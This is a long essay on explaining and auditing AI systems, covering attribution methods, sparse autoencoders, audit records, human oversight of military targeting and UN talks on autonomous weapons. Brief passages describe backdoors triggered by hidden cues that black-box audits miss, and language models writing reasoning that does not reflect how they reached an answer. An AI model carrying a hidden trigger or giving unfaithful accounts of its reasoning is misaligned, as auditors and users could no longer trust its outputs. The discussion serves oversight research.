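A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. One kind, the counterfactual explanation, gives a small change to the input that would have reversed the output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that she would have received the loan if she had owed $1,000 less. A chemist might learn that a model would no longer classify a molecule as toxic if a methyl group replaced its nitro group. Anyone who can run the model can check such an explanation by entering the changed input, and the owner can keep the rest of the model secret.

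Rudin objects that many changes may reverse an output, and the most useful one depends on the person. One applicant may find it easier to save money, another to get a better-paid job. Chemists have a similar problem because the smallest change on paper may produce a molecule that nobody can make. A counterfactual also shows an auditor that the model responds to a change, but not whether that response is justified.

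Feature attribution, another kind of post hoc explanation, gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. The obvious starting point is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. But gradients can miss an important input. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as the dose of a reagent rises from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At a dose of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output would be 0 without the reagent.

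Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this with a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline $x'$, an input meant to represent the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$, adding up the gradients along the way. The share of input $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

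Here $F$ is the model and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps.

Suppose a model predicts a molecule's activity by multiplying two of its properties, so that $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$. The baseline is $(0,0)$ and the molecule is $(2,3)$. The points along the line are $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is $3\alpha$ on this line, and the gradient for $x_2$ is $x_1$, or $2\alpha$. The shares are therefore

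$$\text{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 3\alpha\, d\alpha = 3, \qquad \text{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 3$$

The shares add up to 6, the model's output. With integrated gradients, the shares always sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

A chemist learns from this that the model used both properties and that neither dominated. Removing the first property would reduce the product to zero, though she might conclude from the equal shares that it would only halve the activity. A different model, $G(x_1,x_2) = 1.5x_1 + x_2$, also gives this molecule a score of 6 and each property a share of 3, but with that model, removing the first property would halve the activity. She cannot tell from the shares which of the two models she has.

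The shares also depend on the baseline. If the chemist compares the same molecule with a reference molecule at $(1,1)$, the shares under $F$ become 2 and 3, and the second property now looks more important. Both sets of shares are correct, because each compares the molecule with a different baseline.

Attribution methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. If a model returns the smaller of two inputs, and these are 1 and 3, the integrated gradients method gives all the credit to the first. The Shapley method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective, and say they have not addressed interactions between inputs or the network's logic.

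Even so, attributions can help people find real faults. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that predicts whether molecules are active, they noticed that several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbours. A flaw in the network's design had stopped it from fully combining information about atoms and their bonds.

Chemists usually think in terms of groups of atoms rather than single atoms. In *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore hide a whole group from the network and measure how much the prediction changes. In one molecule with three groups known to be toxic, one of them, an amino group, scored only 0.003 because the other two were enough for the network to keep predicting toxicity. In other molecules, a harmless-looking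 ring scored higher than the toxic groups attached to it. A chemist who relied on these scores might replace the wrong part of the molecule. Wu and colleagues suggest hiding groups in combination as well as one at a time.

Heat maps have a similar limitation. Rudin shows two almost identical heat maps of the same photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute. A heat map that highlights a vehicle would show an officer which part of the image a targeting system had used, but it might look the same whether the system had labelled the vehicle an ambulance or a rocket launcher.

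Attributions may also change when developers retrain a model. In *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining*, Guzzi, Defilippo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to find antibiotics and compared the 20 most important features of each. The overlap they report is equivalent to two lists sharing about 14 features. The differences could come from faults in the explanations, or from the Rashomon effect, in which equally good models rely on different features.

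Rudin argues that post hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong. Defenders can reply that an explanation is still useful as a hypothesis to test. Kovács and colleagues, for example, used an attribution to choose which atom to replace, then checked the network's response. This defence works well for developers who have time to run more tests, but less well for someone who has to accept or reject a single output within minutes.

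### Taking a network apart

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the internal parts of a neural network that cause its outputs, and test each candidate by changing it. They object that attribution only identifies which parts of the input mattered. It can show that a nitro group mattered, but not whether the network treated it as a toxic group or as a sign that the molecule came from a certain family.

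Looking at single units inside the network rarely explains its decisions, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers think a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many units. Researchers train a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to recover these patterns.

Let $h$ be the list of numbers that one layer produces for a given input. The autoencoder first turns $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths, $a_1$ to $a_m$, none of them negative. It then tries to rebuild $h$ as a sum of fixed patterns $d_1$ to $d_m$, each multiplied by its strength:

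$$\hat{h} = a_1d_1 + a_2d_2 + \dots + a_md_m + c$$

where $c$ is a constant. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following total as small as possible:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_m)$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding $h$. The second penalises feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers also fix the length of each pattern, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and enlarging the patterns. The autoencoder might turn a layer of 1,000 units into 20,000 features, with perhaps 50 active for any one molecule.

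The features have no names at first, so a researcher names one by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. If they all contain a nitro group, "nitro group" is a reasonable guess. The researcher should then try new molecules, including some with similar groups, because the feature may respond to something broader. Researchers often have a language model suggest the names, since nobody can inspect tens of thousands of features by hand.

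A feature that is active whenever a nitro group is present may still have no effect on the prediction. To find out, the researcher switches it off by subtracting its contribution from the layer,

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - a_jd_j$$

and lets the rest of the network finish its calculation. If the predicted toxicity falls, and switching off other features of similar strength has little effect, the feature probably helped to cause the prediction. The researcher can also turn it on in a molecule without a nitro group and see whether the predicted toxicity rises. If nothing happens in either test, the feature may be irrelevant, or the network may have another route to the same answer.

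Biologists have begun to use these methods on scientific models. In work published in 2025, Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford University trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a network that learned from protein sequences. Many of the resulting features matched known properties such as binding sites, while far fewer of the network's individual units did. Simon and Zou compared the features with entries in a protein database, which was a more objective way to check the features' names than relying on their own impressions. They also used some features to suggest missing database entries. When they strengthened a feature linked to a repeating pattern of the amino acid glycine, the network assigned glycine a higher probability at other places in the pattern.

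In January 2026 the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente reported on a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. They found that it relied heavily on the length of the fragments. A finding like this could help an auditor, because people can measure fragment length and debate what it means. It might reflect the disease, but it can also depend on how a laboratory handles blood samples, and a new test could tell which explanation is right.

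Rudin's objection to explanations also applies here, since the rebuilt layer $\hat{h}$ never matches $h$ exactly and the missing part may matter. Researchers can reply that they make their changes in the original network, so the effect on its output is real even if the list of features is incomplete. This reply is strong support for the claim that a feature matters, but weak support for the claim that nothing else does, which an auditor needs to rule out a hidden wrong rule.

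Sparse autoencoders also have practical drawbacks. Integrated gradients need only a few hundred calculations, while a sparse autoencoder needs its own training, a large supply of inputs and someone to interpret the results. It also needs access to the network's internal activity, which a company or a ministry may refuse to give. Those who prefer readable models would add that a sparse autoencoder recovers only part of what can be seen in a readable model from the start. That argument is persuasive if a readable model does the job equally well, but no existing points table can do what ESM-2 does.

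### Reading what the model writes

Language models offer another kind of explanation, because they can write out their reasoning before they answer. For example, ether0, a chemistry model that the research organisation FutureHouse released in 2025, reasons in English before proposing a molecule. A chemist can read this reasoning in a minute, without special tools or access to the network's internal activity.

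Written reasoning differs from a post hoc explanation because the model produces it before the answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the model also does many calculations for each word, and nothing forces it to write down the ones that mattered. It may settle on a molecule early and then write a plausible argument for it, much as people may explain why they chose a photograph that they didn't actually choose. Researchers can look for this by deleting or altering a step in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

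Specialists in mechanistic interpretability therefore regard the model's written explanation as one more output that needs explaining. Defenders of such explanations can answer that an argument may be worth reading even if it did not produce the answer. If a model writes that a certain group will make a molecule break down in water, a chemist can check the claim and reject the molecule if it is true, regardless of how the network produced it. This works best when the written argument is complete, as in a mathematical proof. The reasons for expecting a new molecule to bind to a protein are rarely that conclusive, so the chemist has to rely partly on the model's judgment and needs to know whether the text describes how the model reached it.

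## The case for auditing records and organisations

A chemist who can't tell whether a model's written reasoning is genuine can still ask who chose the model, what they wanted it to do, and why they thought it was good enough. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that somebody can always answer such questions about software, so no system is wholly inscrutable. For example, an advertising company knows what it built its system to achieve and measures how often people click, even if it can't say why one person saw a particular advert. Kroll thinks critics who call such a system unknowable look for reasons in the software's workings instead of asking the people who built and deployed it for theirs.

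The argument has four premises. People build every system for a purpose. They make choices along the way, such as which data to use, and can write down each choice and the reason for it. The system's behaviour follows closely enough from those choices that the record can explain it. Someone outside the team can obtain the record and act on it.

Safety-critical engineering supports the first two premises. Aircraft designers start with properties that must always hold, such as the control surfaces responding whenever the pilot moves a control. They then derive requirements from those properties, such as having several actuators in case one fails. Kroll accepts that many software teams keep poor records, or apply a learning algorithm to data without deciding what it should capture, but he calls this malpractice rather than a limit on what people can know. That standard is reasonable for developers,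 but it doesn't help an auditor whose system came without records. Kroll also concedes that design records rarely reach the people who need them for reviews.

### Does behaviour follow from recorded choices?

The premise about behaviour is the most doubtful, because two teams can make identical choices and still end up with different networks if their random starting weights differ. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in some of their random starting weights. They performed about equally well on the standard test, but their performance varied more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. There were only 287 of these images, but a statistical test suggested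 that the small sample was unlikely to explain the greater variation.

In drug discovery, changing the random seed used to train a model can change most of its shortlist. In *From Benchmarks to the Bench*, Qiu, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a network three times to predict which molecules act on which proteins, changing only the seed. The three versions had similar test scores, between 0.908 and 0.922 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each version then selected the ten best of 468 molecules for each protein, and any two versions shared only about two choices on average. Random lists would share about 0.2, so the overlap was far greater than chance, but most of each list still depended on the seed. When the researchers compared the choices with published laboratory measurements, no version had clearly found a larger number of active molecules than the others.

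Kroll could reply that a team can record the seed too. He holds that developers can make any system reproducible, even one that uses randomness. With the seed, the data and the code, an auditor could in principle rebuild the network and get the same list. But nobody chose the seed because it favoured a particular molecule. An auditor can learn from the record why the team trusted the network, but not why the network ranked this molecule above another. A laboratory that only wants active molecules may not mind, since the lists did about equally well. If a targeting system behaved this way, its nomination of a particular person could depend on an arbitrary number.

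Medsker and Virmani (2026) write in *The accountability vacuum* that a system's apparent decisions always reflect objectives and constraints that people chose, but also that no individual fully controls what the system does. Both can be true, just as a dog's owner may be responsible for a bite that nobody could have predicted. Kroll's argument is a good account of who is responsible, but auditors still have to test the system, as Kroll himself recommends. They could also ask the developer to retrain it with several random seeds and record how many of its selections change.

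### What the records should contain

Documentation of training data describes where the data came from, who labelled them and what is missing. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. An auditor who knew that surgeons had marked some lesions before the photographs were taken would have had good reason to test whether the network relied on the marks. Documentation of the model covers its design, intended uses and test results. Developers often publish a short summary called a model card. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) consider model cards less informative than full records of training and testing.

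Version records identify the weights, software and settings behind an output. Qiu and colleagues compared thirteen published systems for matching drugs to proteins. In 78% of comparisons, two systems selected entirely different sets of ten molecules for the same protein, so an auditor has to know which system a laboratory used. The auditor also needs the settings, because one of the systems, UniDTI, scores a molecule differently depending on what else is in the same batch. Someone who re-ran one molecule on its own might get a different score and wrongly suspect that the laboratory had falsified its records.

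Developers should also state the context of use, meaning the specific question people use the model to answer and the role its output plays in their decision. Qiu and colleagues tested a system called MAMMAL pKd by having it choose, from 65 proteins, the five that each of 79 molecules was most likely to inhibit. On average, 1.11 of the five choices were right, compared with 0.61 for random choices. But the lists did almost as well when the researchers swapped them between molecules, because the system tended to recommend the same proteins each time. It might help a laboratory find some kind of activity, but it would be a poor guide to which protein a particular drug acts on. The description "predicts interactions between drugs and proteins" would not distinguish between these uses.

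A decision log covers a single selection. To reconstruct why a molecule went to the laboratory or a vehicle went onto a target list, an outsider would need at least the following:

| | Molecule sent for testing | Vehicle nominated as a target |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which protein the molecule should block, and what counts as success | What kind of vehicle the officers were looking for, where and when |
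| System | Exact weights, software version and settings | The same, plus the sensors that supplied its data |
| Input | The full list of candidates, the structures entered and the batch | Images and other intelligence, with times, places and known gaps |
| Output | Scores and ranks, including near misses, and the cut-off | The identification, its confidence score, the alternatives and the threshold |
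| Human choice | Who picked the molecule, what they saw, and why they passed over others | Who approved the target, what they saw and for how long, their reasons, and the civilian harm they expected |
| Outcome | The measured activity, including failures | What investigators found afterwards, or that nobody investigated |

The cut-off and the threshold are easy to leave out of a record because someone usually sets them long before the selection. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) criticises talk of a human "in the loop" partly because such talk ignores these earlier choices. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but only on the loop if it covers just speed and distance from the car ahead. Similarly, a log that starts when an officer first sees a nominated target would leave out whoever decided how confident the system had to be before it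 nominated a target.

A safety case, which Kroll calls an assurance case, is a structured argument from evidence to a claim that a risk is acceptable, written to convince a sceptical expert. Suppose a developer claims that a system will mistake an ambulance for a military vehicle less than 1% of the time in daylight, and that this is acceptable because an officer checks every identification. The developer might support the error rate with 300 independent tests without a mistake, and the claim about the officer with exercises in which officers caught mistakes that the testers had planted. An auditor can object to a particular step. For example, the tests may all have taken place in summer, or the officers may have had ten minutes in the exercises but will have twenty seconds in combat. The developer usually writes the safety case and can leave out a hazard, so the auditor also has to look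 for dangers that it doesn't mention.

### What the auditor can see

An auditor who can only send queries to a system and look at its outputs has what Casper and colleagues call black-box access. This is enough for behavioural testing, but the auditor will mostly find faults that someone thought to look for. A backdoor is easy to miss because it makes the system misbehave only in response to a hidden trigger, such as a certain symbol in an image. A developer who knows the test cases in advance can also correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

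With access to the weights and internal activity, an auditor can calculate how to change each pixel of an image to push the network towards a mistake, which is much faster than trying changes at random. The auditor can also train a copy a little further to see whether harmful abilities that the developer suppressed come back. Casper and colleagues argue that such access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot tailors its answers to users' politics. If a second program can't predict from the chatbot's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot probably isn't tailoring its answers. This is better evidence than a handful of neutral answers, but the second program may have been too weak to detect the information.

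To find faults in how people built or tested the system, the auditor needs the training data, the code and conversations with staff. The auditor may find test cases in the training data, which would make the test scores too high. Internal reports can reveal failures that the developer never published, and staff can explain why they accepted them.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* surveys techniques but does not compare the faults that auditors found with different levels of access, so it does not show how much each level adds in practice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence of how the system behaves and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. These positions are compatible, because a minimum need not be sufficient. Queries show how a system behaves in practice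 only if the auditor tests the version people use, and confirming that requires records or deeper access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems. The lowest level matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. Access can be easier in drug discovery. Qiu and colleagues could run all thirteen systems themselves because the developers had released the weights.

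### Who pays, and who can stop the system

Access is of limited use if the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers usually grant access through private contracts and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want auditors to be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Under their proposal, a company could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. The company's board would receive the full report, and the public might see a version without the sensitive details.

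These measures would make a report more honest, but they would not give its writer the power to stop a system. Someone with authority, such as a board, a customer or a regulator, has to be able and willing to reject it. Kroll warns that good audit data alone do not create accountability, because the authorities may fail to act on them. How often drug regulators and weapons reviewers do act is a separate factual question.

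### Paperwork and secrecy

A team can keep complete records of a bad decision, because traceability does not establish whether a decision was justified. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a technical standard that defines traceability as the degree to which people can establish relationships between items, such as a requirement and the test that verifies it. Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditing could be reduced to completing checklists.

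Defenders of records can reply that auditors should check the records against the system. Suppose 10% of the outputs in a log are false. If an auditor picks 20 entries at random and re-runs the system on them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. This check is good at detecting invented outputs, but it can't detect invented reasons. For example, re-running a targeting system won't show whether the officer who approved a strike looked at the footage.

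Companies may refuse access to protect trade secrets, which is a good reason to control how auditors work but a weak reason to exclude them. Casper and colleagues say that auditors can run their analyses through an interface that does not let them copy the weights, although designing one that is both secure and flexible is still an open research problem. Auditors can also work in a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs more than 300 inspectors to examine nuclear facilities on site. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass knowledge to competitors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

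State secrecy is harder to deal with. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025) discusses the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's metaphor for AI in national security, in which the inner box is the opaque system and the outer box is the secrecy that traditionally surrounds national security. Secrecy and opacity each make the other harder to overcome. Outside experts could make up for the opacity by testing the system, but they have no access to it, while officials with security clearance may have access but lack the expertise to understand what they find.

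Patel (2025) reviews Deeks's book on the subject in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* and describes the consequences she expects in the United States. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially if a private contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not learn why an AI-powered weapon failed or how much autonomy it had, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. They may also be reluctant to find out, because both parties see AI as essential to competing with China.

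Deeks proposes a law that would restrict high-risk uses and require reports to Congress like those on covert action. Patel thinks this would be an improvement, but points out that such reports are designed for separate, identifiable actions, while a system that supports commanders may run continuously. Congress would have to specify which outputs or incidents to report, and its members and staff may lack the expertise to assess them.

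Patel thinks governments can reveal more than they usually claim. Congress has required officials to consider declassifying important opinions of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. The published versions, though partly blacked out, have helped the public understand how some programmes work and whether agencies followed the rules. Patel suggests doing the same with the lists of high-impact AI systems that a 2024 presidential memorandum required agencies to compile. Such lists would show which kinds of system exist, but not whether a particular strike was justified. Deeks also proposes an expert board with access to secrets. It could examine individual decisions if it received the logs and test results. The public would still have to trust the board, which would sit within the executive branch. Patel wrote in July 2025 that the administration was making sweeping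 cuts to the staff and budgets of oversight offices, and she wants Congress to set minimum staffing levels for them.

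## The case that human checking fails and use should be limited

Adding staff to an oversight office won't help if reviewers can't catch a system's mistakes, and some critics think they usually can't. These critics argue that a reviewer usually can't see why the system made a choice, and often lacks the time or independent evidence to judge it another way. Reviewers then tend to go along with the system, and they still take the blame when it is wrong. The critics conclude that requiring a person to sign off on each decision makes the system look legitimate without making it safer, and that governments should limit what people may use it for.

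Governments and companies already rely on such rules. DiNapoli notes that US policy forbids agencies to use AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for fully autonomous weapons. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar (2026) objects that Anthropic, in refusing, seems to treat the mere presence of a human who authorises an attack as the main safeguard.

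### What the reviewer approves

The neuroscientist Uri Maoz uses the term "intention gap" for the difference between what a system calculates and what a person can understand before approving it. *Why Having 'Humans in the Loop' in an AI War is an Illusion* (Maoz, 2026) concludes that people who use such systems do not understand what they are approving.

Suppose an officer asks an AI system for the best time to destroy a bridge that carries military supplies. The system recommends eight in the morning. The officer knows that the bridge is a lawful target and approves the attack without knowing why the system selected that hour. Commuter traffic on the bridge is heaviest then, and the system may have selected that time because wrecked cars would slow the repair crews.

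The gap is probably widest for systems that choose between plans, like the one in this example. A network that only labels vehicles may rely on the wrong cue, but it has no plan that could be hidden from a reviewer. The officer could have avoided the mistake without understanding the system, by asking how many civilians cross the bridge at eight. So opacity makes review fail only when the reviewer doesn't know what to ask or has no way to get an answer.

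A reply to Maoz, *measure what the machine does not what it means*, agrees that armed forces are pushing systems they do not fully understand into war, but its title points to behavioural testing as the remedy. Testers could run the planner on hundreds of bridges and compare its recommended times with the traffic. That would expose this particular preference, but only if someone thought to check traffic.

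### Time, evidence and deference

Unlike a chemist, who can run tests in a laboratory, an officer has to rely on the intelligence available before the attack and the time the schedule allows. Suppose a system nominates 100 buildings a day and a proper check of each takes half an hour, for a total of 50 hours. Two officers on ten-hour shifts have 20 hours between them, or 12 minutes per building. Their commander can find more officers, accept fewer nominations or let the checks get shorter. Shorter checks are the easiest option because nobody sees the consequences that day.

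*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that short decision times, automation bias and machine speed turn supervision into rubber-stamping. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, has published a warning that the American military's model of the human role rests on unrealistic assumptions about how people think and work with AI.

The most systematic version of this argument concerns civilian government. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that staff be free to overrule the machine, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that people can't perform the oversight these policies assign them. How often reviewers defer to the machine is a question for experiments,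 and the answer may differ between a welfare office and a military headquarters.

Green's further claim is that oversight rules legitimise faulty systems and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. A little arithmetic shows when this would make things worse. If a system nominates $N$ targets, a fraction $e$ of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches a fraction $c$ of the mistakes, the number of wrong attacks is

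$$N \times e \times (1 - c)$$

If an AI system nominates 1,000 targets and 10% are wrong, a reviewer who catches a tenth of the mistakes reduces the wrong attacks from 100 to 90. But if a government allows 1,200 nominations because a reviewer signs off on them, there will be 108 wrong attacks, more than if nobody had reviewed the original 1,000. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes leaves 20 wrong attacks per 1,000 nominations, so use would have to grow fivefold to cancel the benefit.

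Green's claim about safety therefore depends on how many mistakes reviewers catch and how much extra use of AI their presence allows. Researchers can plant errors and count how many reviewers catch, but the extra use is much harder to establish because nobody knows what a government would have permitted without a reviewer's signature.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how responsibility for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over what an automated system did. Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator can absorb the blame and protect the machine.

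One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. An indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, so the operators believed it had shut. Many people still blamed the accident on the operators' errors. A few famous accidents can't show how often this happens, and operators sometimes deserve part of the blame. But her argument is a reason to distrust an arrangement in which an officer signs for a target he couldn't check. If the officer takes the blame, the people who bought the system and set its thresholds have less reason to fix it.

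*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns lawmakers against "scapegoating" people for failures they could not control. It distinguishes arrangements in which a person only monitors a system, takes a single action at the end, or interacts with it throughout. Any of these could satisfy a law that requires only a human in the loop.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) calls the mistake behind many such laws the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from lists engineers once made of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into the trap when they notice that an algorithm can't do something, add a person who can, and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. But the two may work badly together. For example, a person who has watched a reliable system for months may be slow to react when it fails.

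Lawmakers also tend not to specify what the human checker is supposed to do. Crootof and colleagues describe several possible roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons for a decision, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. An officer can slow an attack without knowing anything about the target, but needs time and evidence to correct a mistake. An officer whose job is to take responsibility may be unable to do either. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to choose the role deliberately and regulate the person and the machine as one system. Their argument counts against badly designed checking more than against checking in general, and it supports limiting use only where no workable design exists.

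### Three kinds of limit

The best-known proposal for limiting weapons comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention after someone has activated them. On 12 May 2021 it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and any that attack people. It would allow others within limits. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) states that the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons.

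A ban based only on a weapon's effects might not cover an opaque network that recognises warships, because its effects might be quite predictable after thousands of tests at sea, even if nobody could explain how it tells one ship from another. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) has broader wording, which covers weapons whose "functioning and effects" people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. That could rule out the same network however well it performed. The paper is most concerned about weapons that continue to learn after activation. The case for banning these is strong, because the weapon will have changed since anyone tested it.

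The ICRC would also limit the type of target, the area, the duration and the situation. It would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because other objects can change use. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon, and a weapon activated in the morning might not detect the change. The ICRC also wants to exclude places where civilians are present, because even a tank may be parked beside a hospital.

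These limits make auditing easier. The ICRC holds that a commander must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. That may be feasible for a weapon searching for radars over open sea for twenty minutes, but hardly for one searching for pickup trucks over a city for a week. Narrow limits also keep the conditions of use closer to those in which the weapon was tested. Armed forces already observe many of these limits. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships, mostly away from civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene.

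However, the ICRC's paper does not cover systems that recommend targets to a person. The ban would not apply to an officer who spends a few seconds on each recommendation and presses "confirm", although this is the arrangement Elish and Green criticise. In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that oversight of military AI in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran nominally met the requirement for a human in the loop, but that incentives, political pressure and opacity undermined it.

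A limit on roles would address this. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. Military secrecy would make public review difficult, but a ministry could still require the evidence. A stricter rule would forbid any role in which a person only checks finished outputs. For instance, an officer might have to identify the target from the original images before seeing the system's answer. This would reduce the temptation to defer to the system, but it would also sacrifice much of the speed for which the armed forces wanted it.

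### Where the UN talks stand

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to conclude a legal instrument by 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, 2023).

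On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument, including a description of the weapons and a requirement for human judgment and control, but left open whether it would be binding. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had praised the July draft, which called for these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. But it noted that the draft did not ban targeting people and no longer restricted targets to objects that are military by nature. In the United Nations' transcript of a preparatory meeting for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complains that a few delegations then introduced further changes at the last minute, and that important paragraphs were lost. Russia says that it sees no convincing case for new prohibitions and that each state should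 decide how to exercise human control.

The convention's members make decisions by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. At the review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, seven countries including Austria, Brazil and Mexico could not get all the others to agree to open negotiations on rules. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) quotes the ICRC, which regretted the outcome and pointed to a call that 163 states had made a month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, to negotiate an instrument. At the end of 2026, the general laws of war apply to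 autonomous weapons, but the convention has no protocol on them.

### What commanders already accept

Commanders have long relied on soldiers whose minds they can't read and on dogs that find explosives by a scent no person can detect. The philosopher Nathan Wood suggests that people who use opaque systems should be more like dog handlers, training with one system until they know its habits and can tell when to distrust it. This is a practical idea, and it doesn't require knowing how the system works inside.

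Learning to spot a system's errors from its habits depends on those habits staying the same, which they may not if a developer retrains the system. It also depends on the user finding out about mistakes. When a detection dog indicates an empty box, its handler finds out immediately. An officer using an AI system may never learn whether the man in a car was a fighter, and could grow more confident without getting better at spotting errors.

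Military writers add that targeting is a command process with several reviewers. Analysts develop a target, lawyers advise on it, planners choose a weapon and a commander decides. If three people each independently miss half of the mistakes, only one mistake in eight gets through. If all three rely on the same misleading output, close to half may get through. So the number of separate sources of evidence is a better guide to how many mistakes will be caught than the number of people in the process.

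Speed is a better argument for removing the human from decisions with some weapons than with others. The Cipher Brief's *the limits of human oversight at machine speed* warns that an enemy who removes the human from certain decisions will act far faster than one who doesn't. A ship under missile attack may have no time for a human decision, but the ICRC's proposal would still allow a supervised system that shoots down missiles. The argument is much weaker for a strike on a house that analysts have watched for days.

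Opponents of limits also point out that a human check can make results worse. A writer in War on the Rocks argues that a system sometimes works better without a human in the loop, and Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, criticises the impulse to require a human despite evidence that automation is effective in areas such as health care and transport. Refusing a more accurate system can lead to more deaths. If officers choose the wrong target in 10 of every 100 attacks and a system does so in 5, banning the system would lead to five more attacks on the wrong target per hundred.

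That conclusion assumes the army carries out the same number of attacks either way. If the system lets it attack three times as often, the wrong attacks rise from 10 to 15. The conclusion also assumes that somebody has established both error rates under wartime conditions, which requires knowing afterwards who or what the attacks hit.

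## Materials: checking predicted compounds in the laboratory

Chemists still disagree about what one automated laboratory made in 17 days of work, even though materials design should be the easiest field in which to check an AI system's output instead of understanding the system. A chemist can keep a sample and let a rival laboratory measure it again, which an officer cannot do after an air strike. Chemists have argued mostly about how to read the automated laboratory's X-ray measurements, and very little about the AI that planned its experiments.

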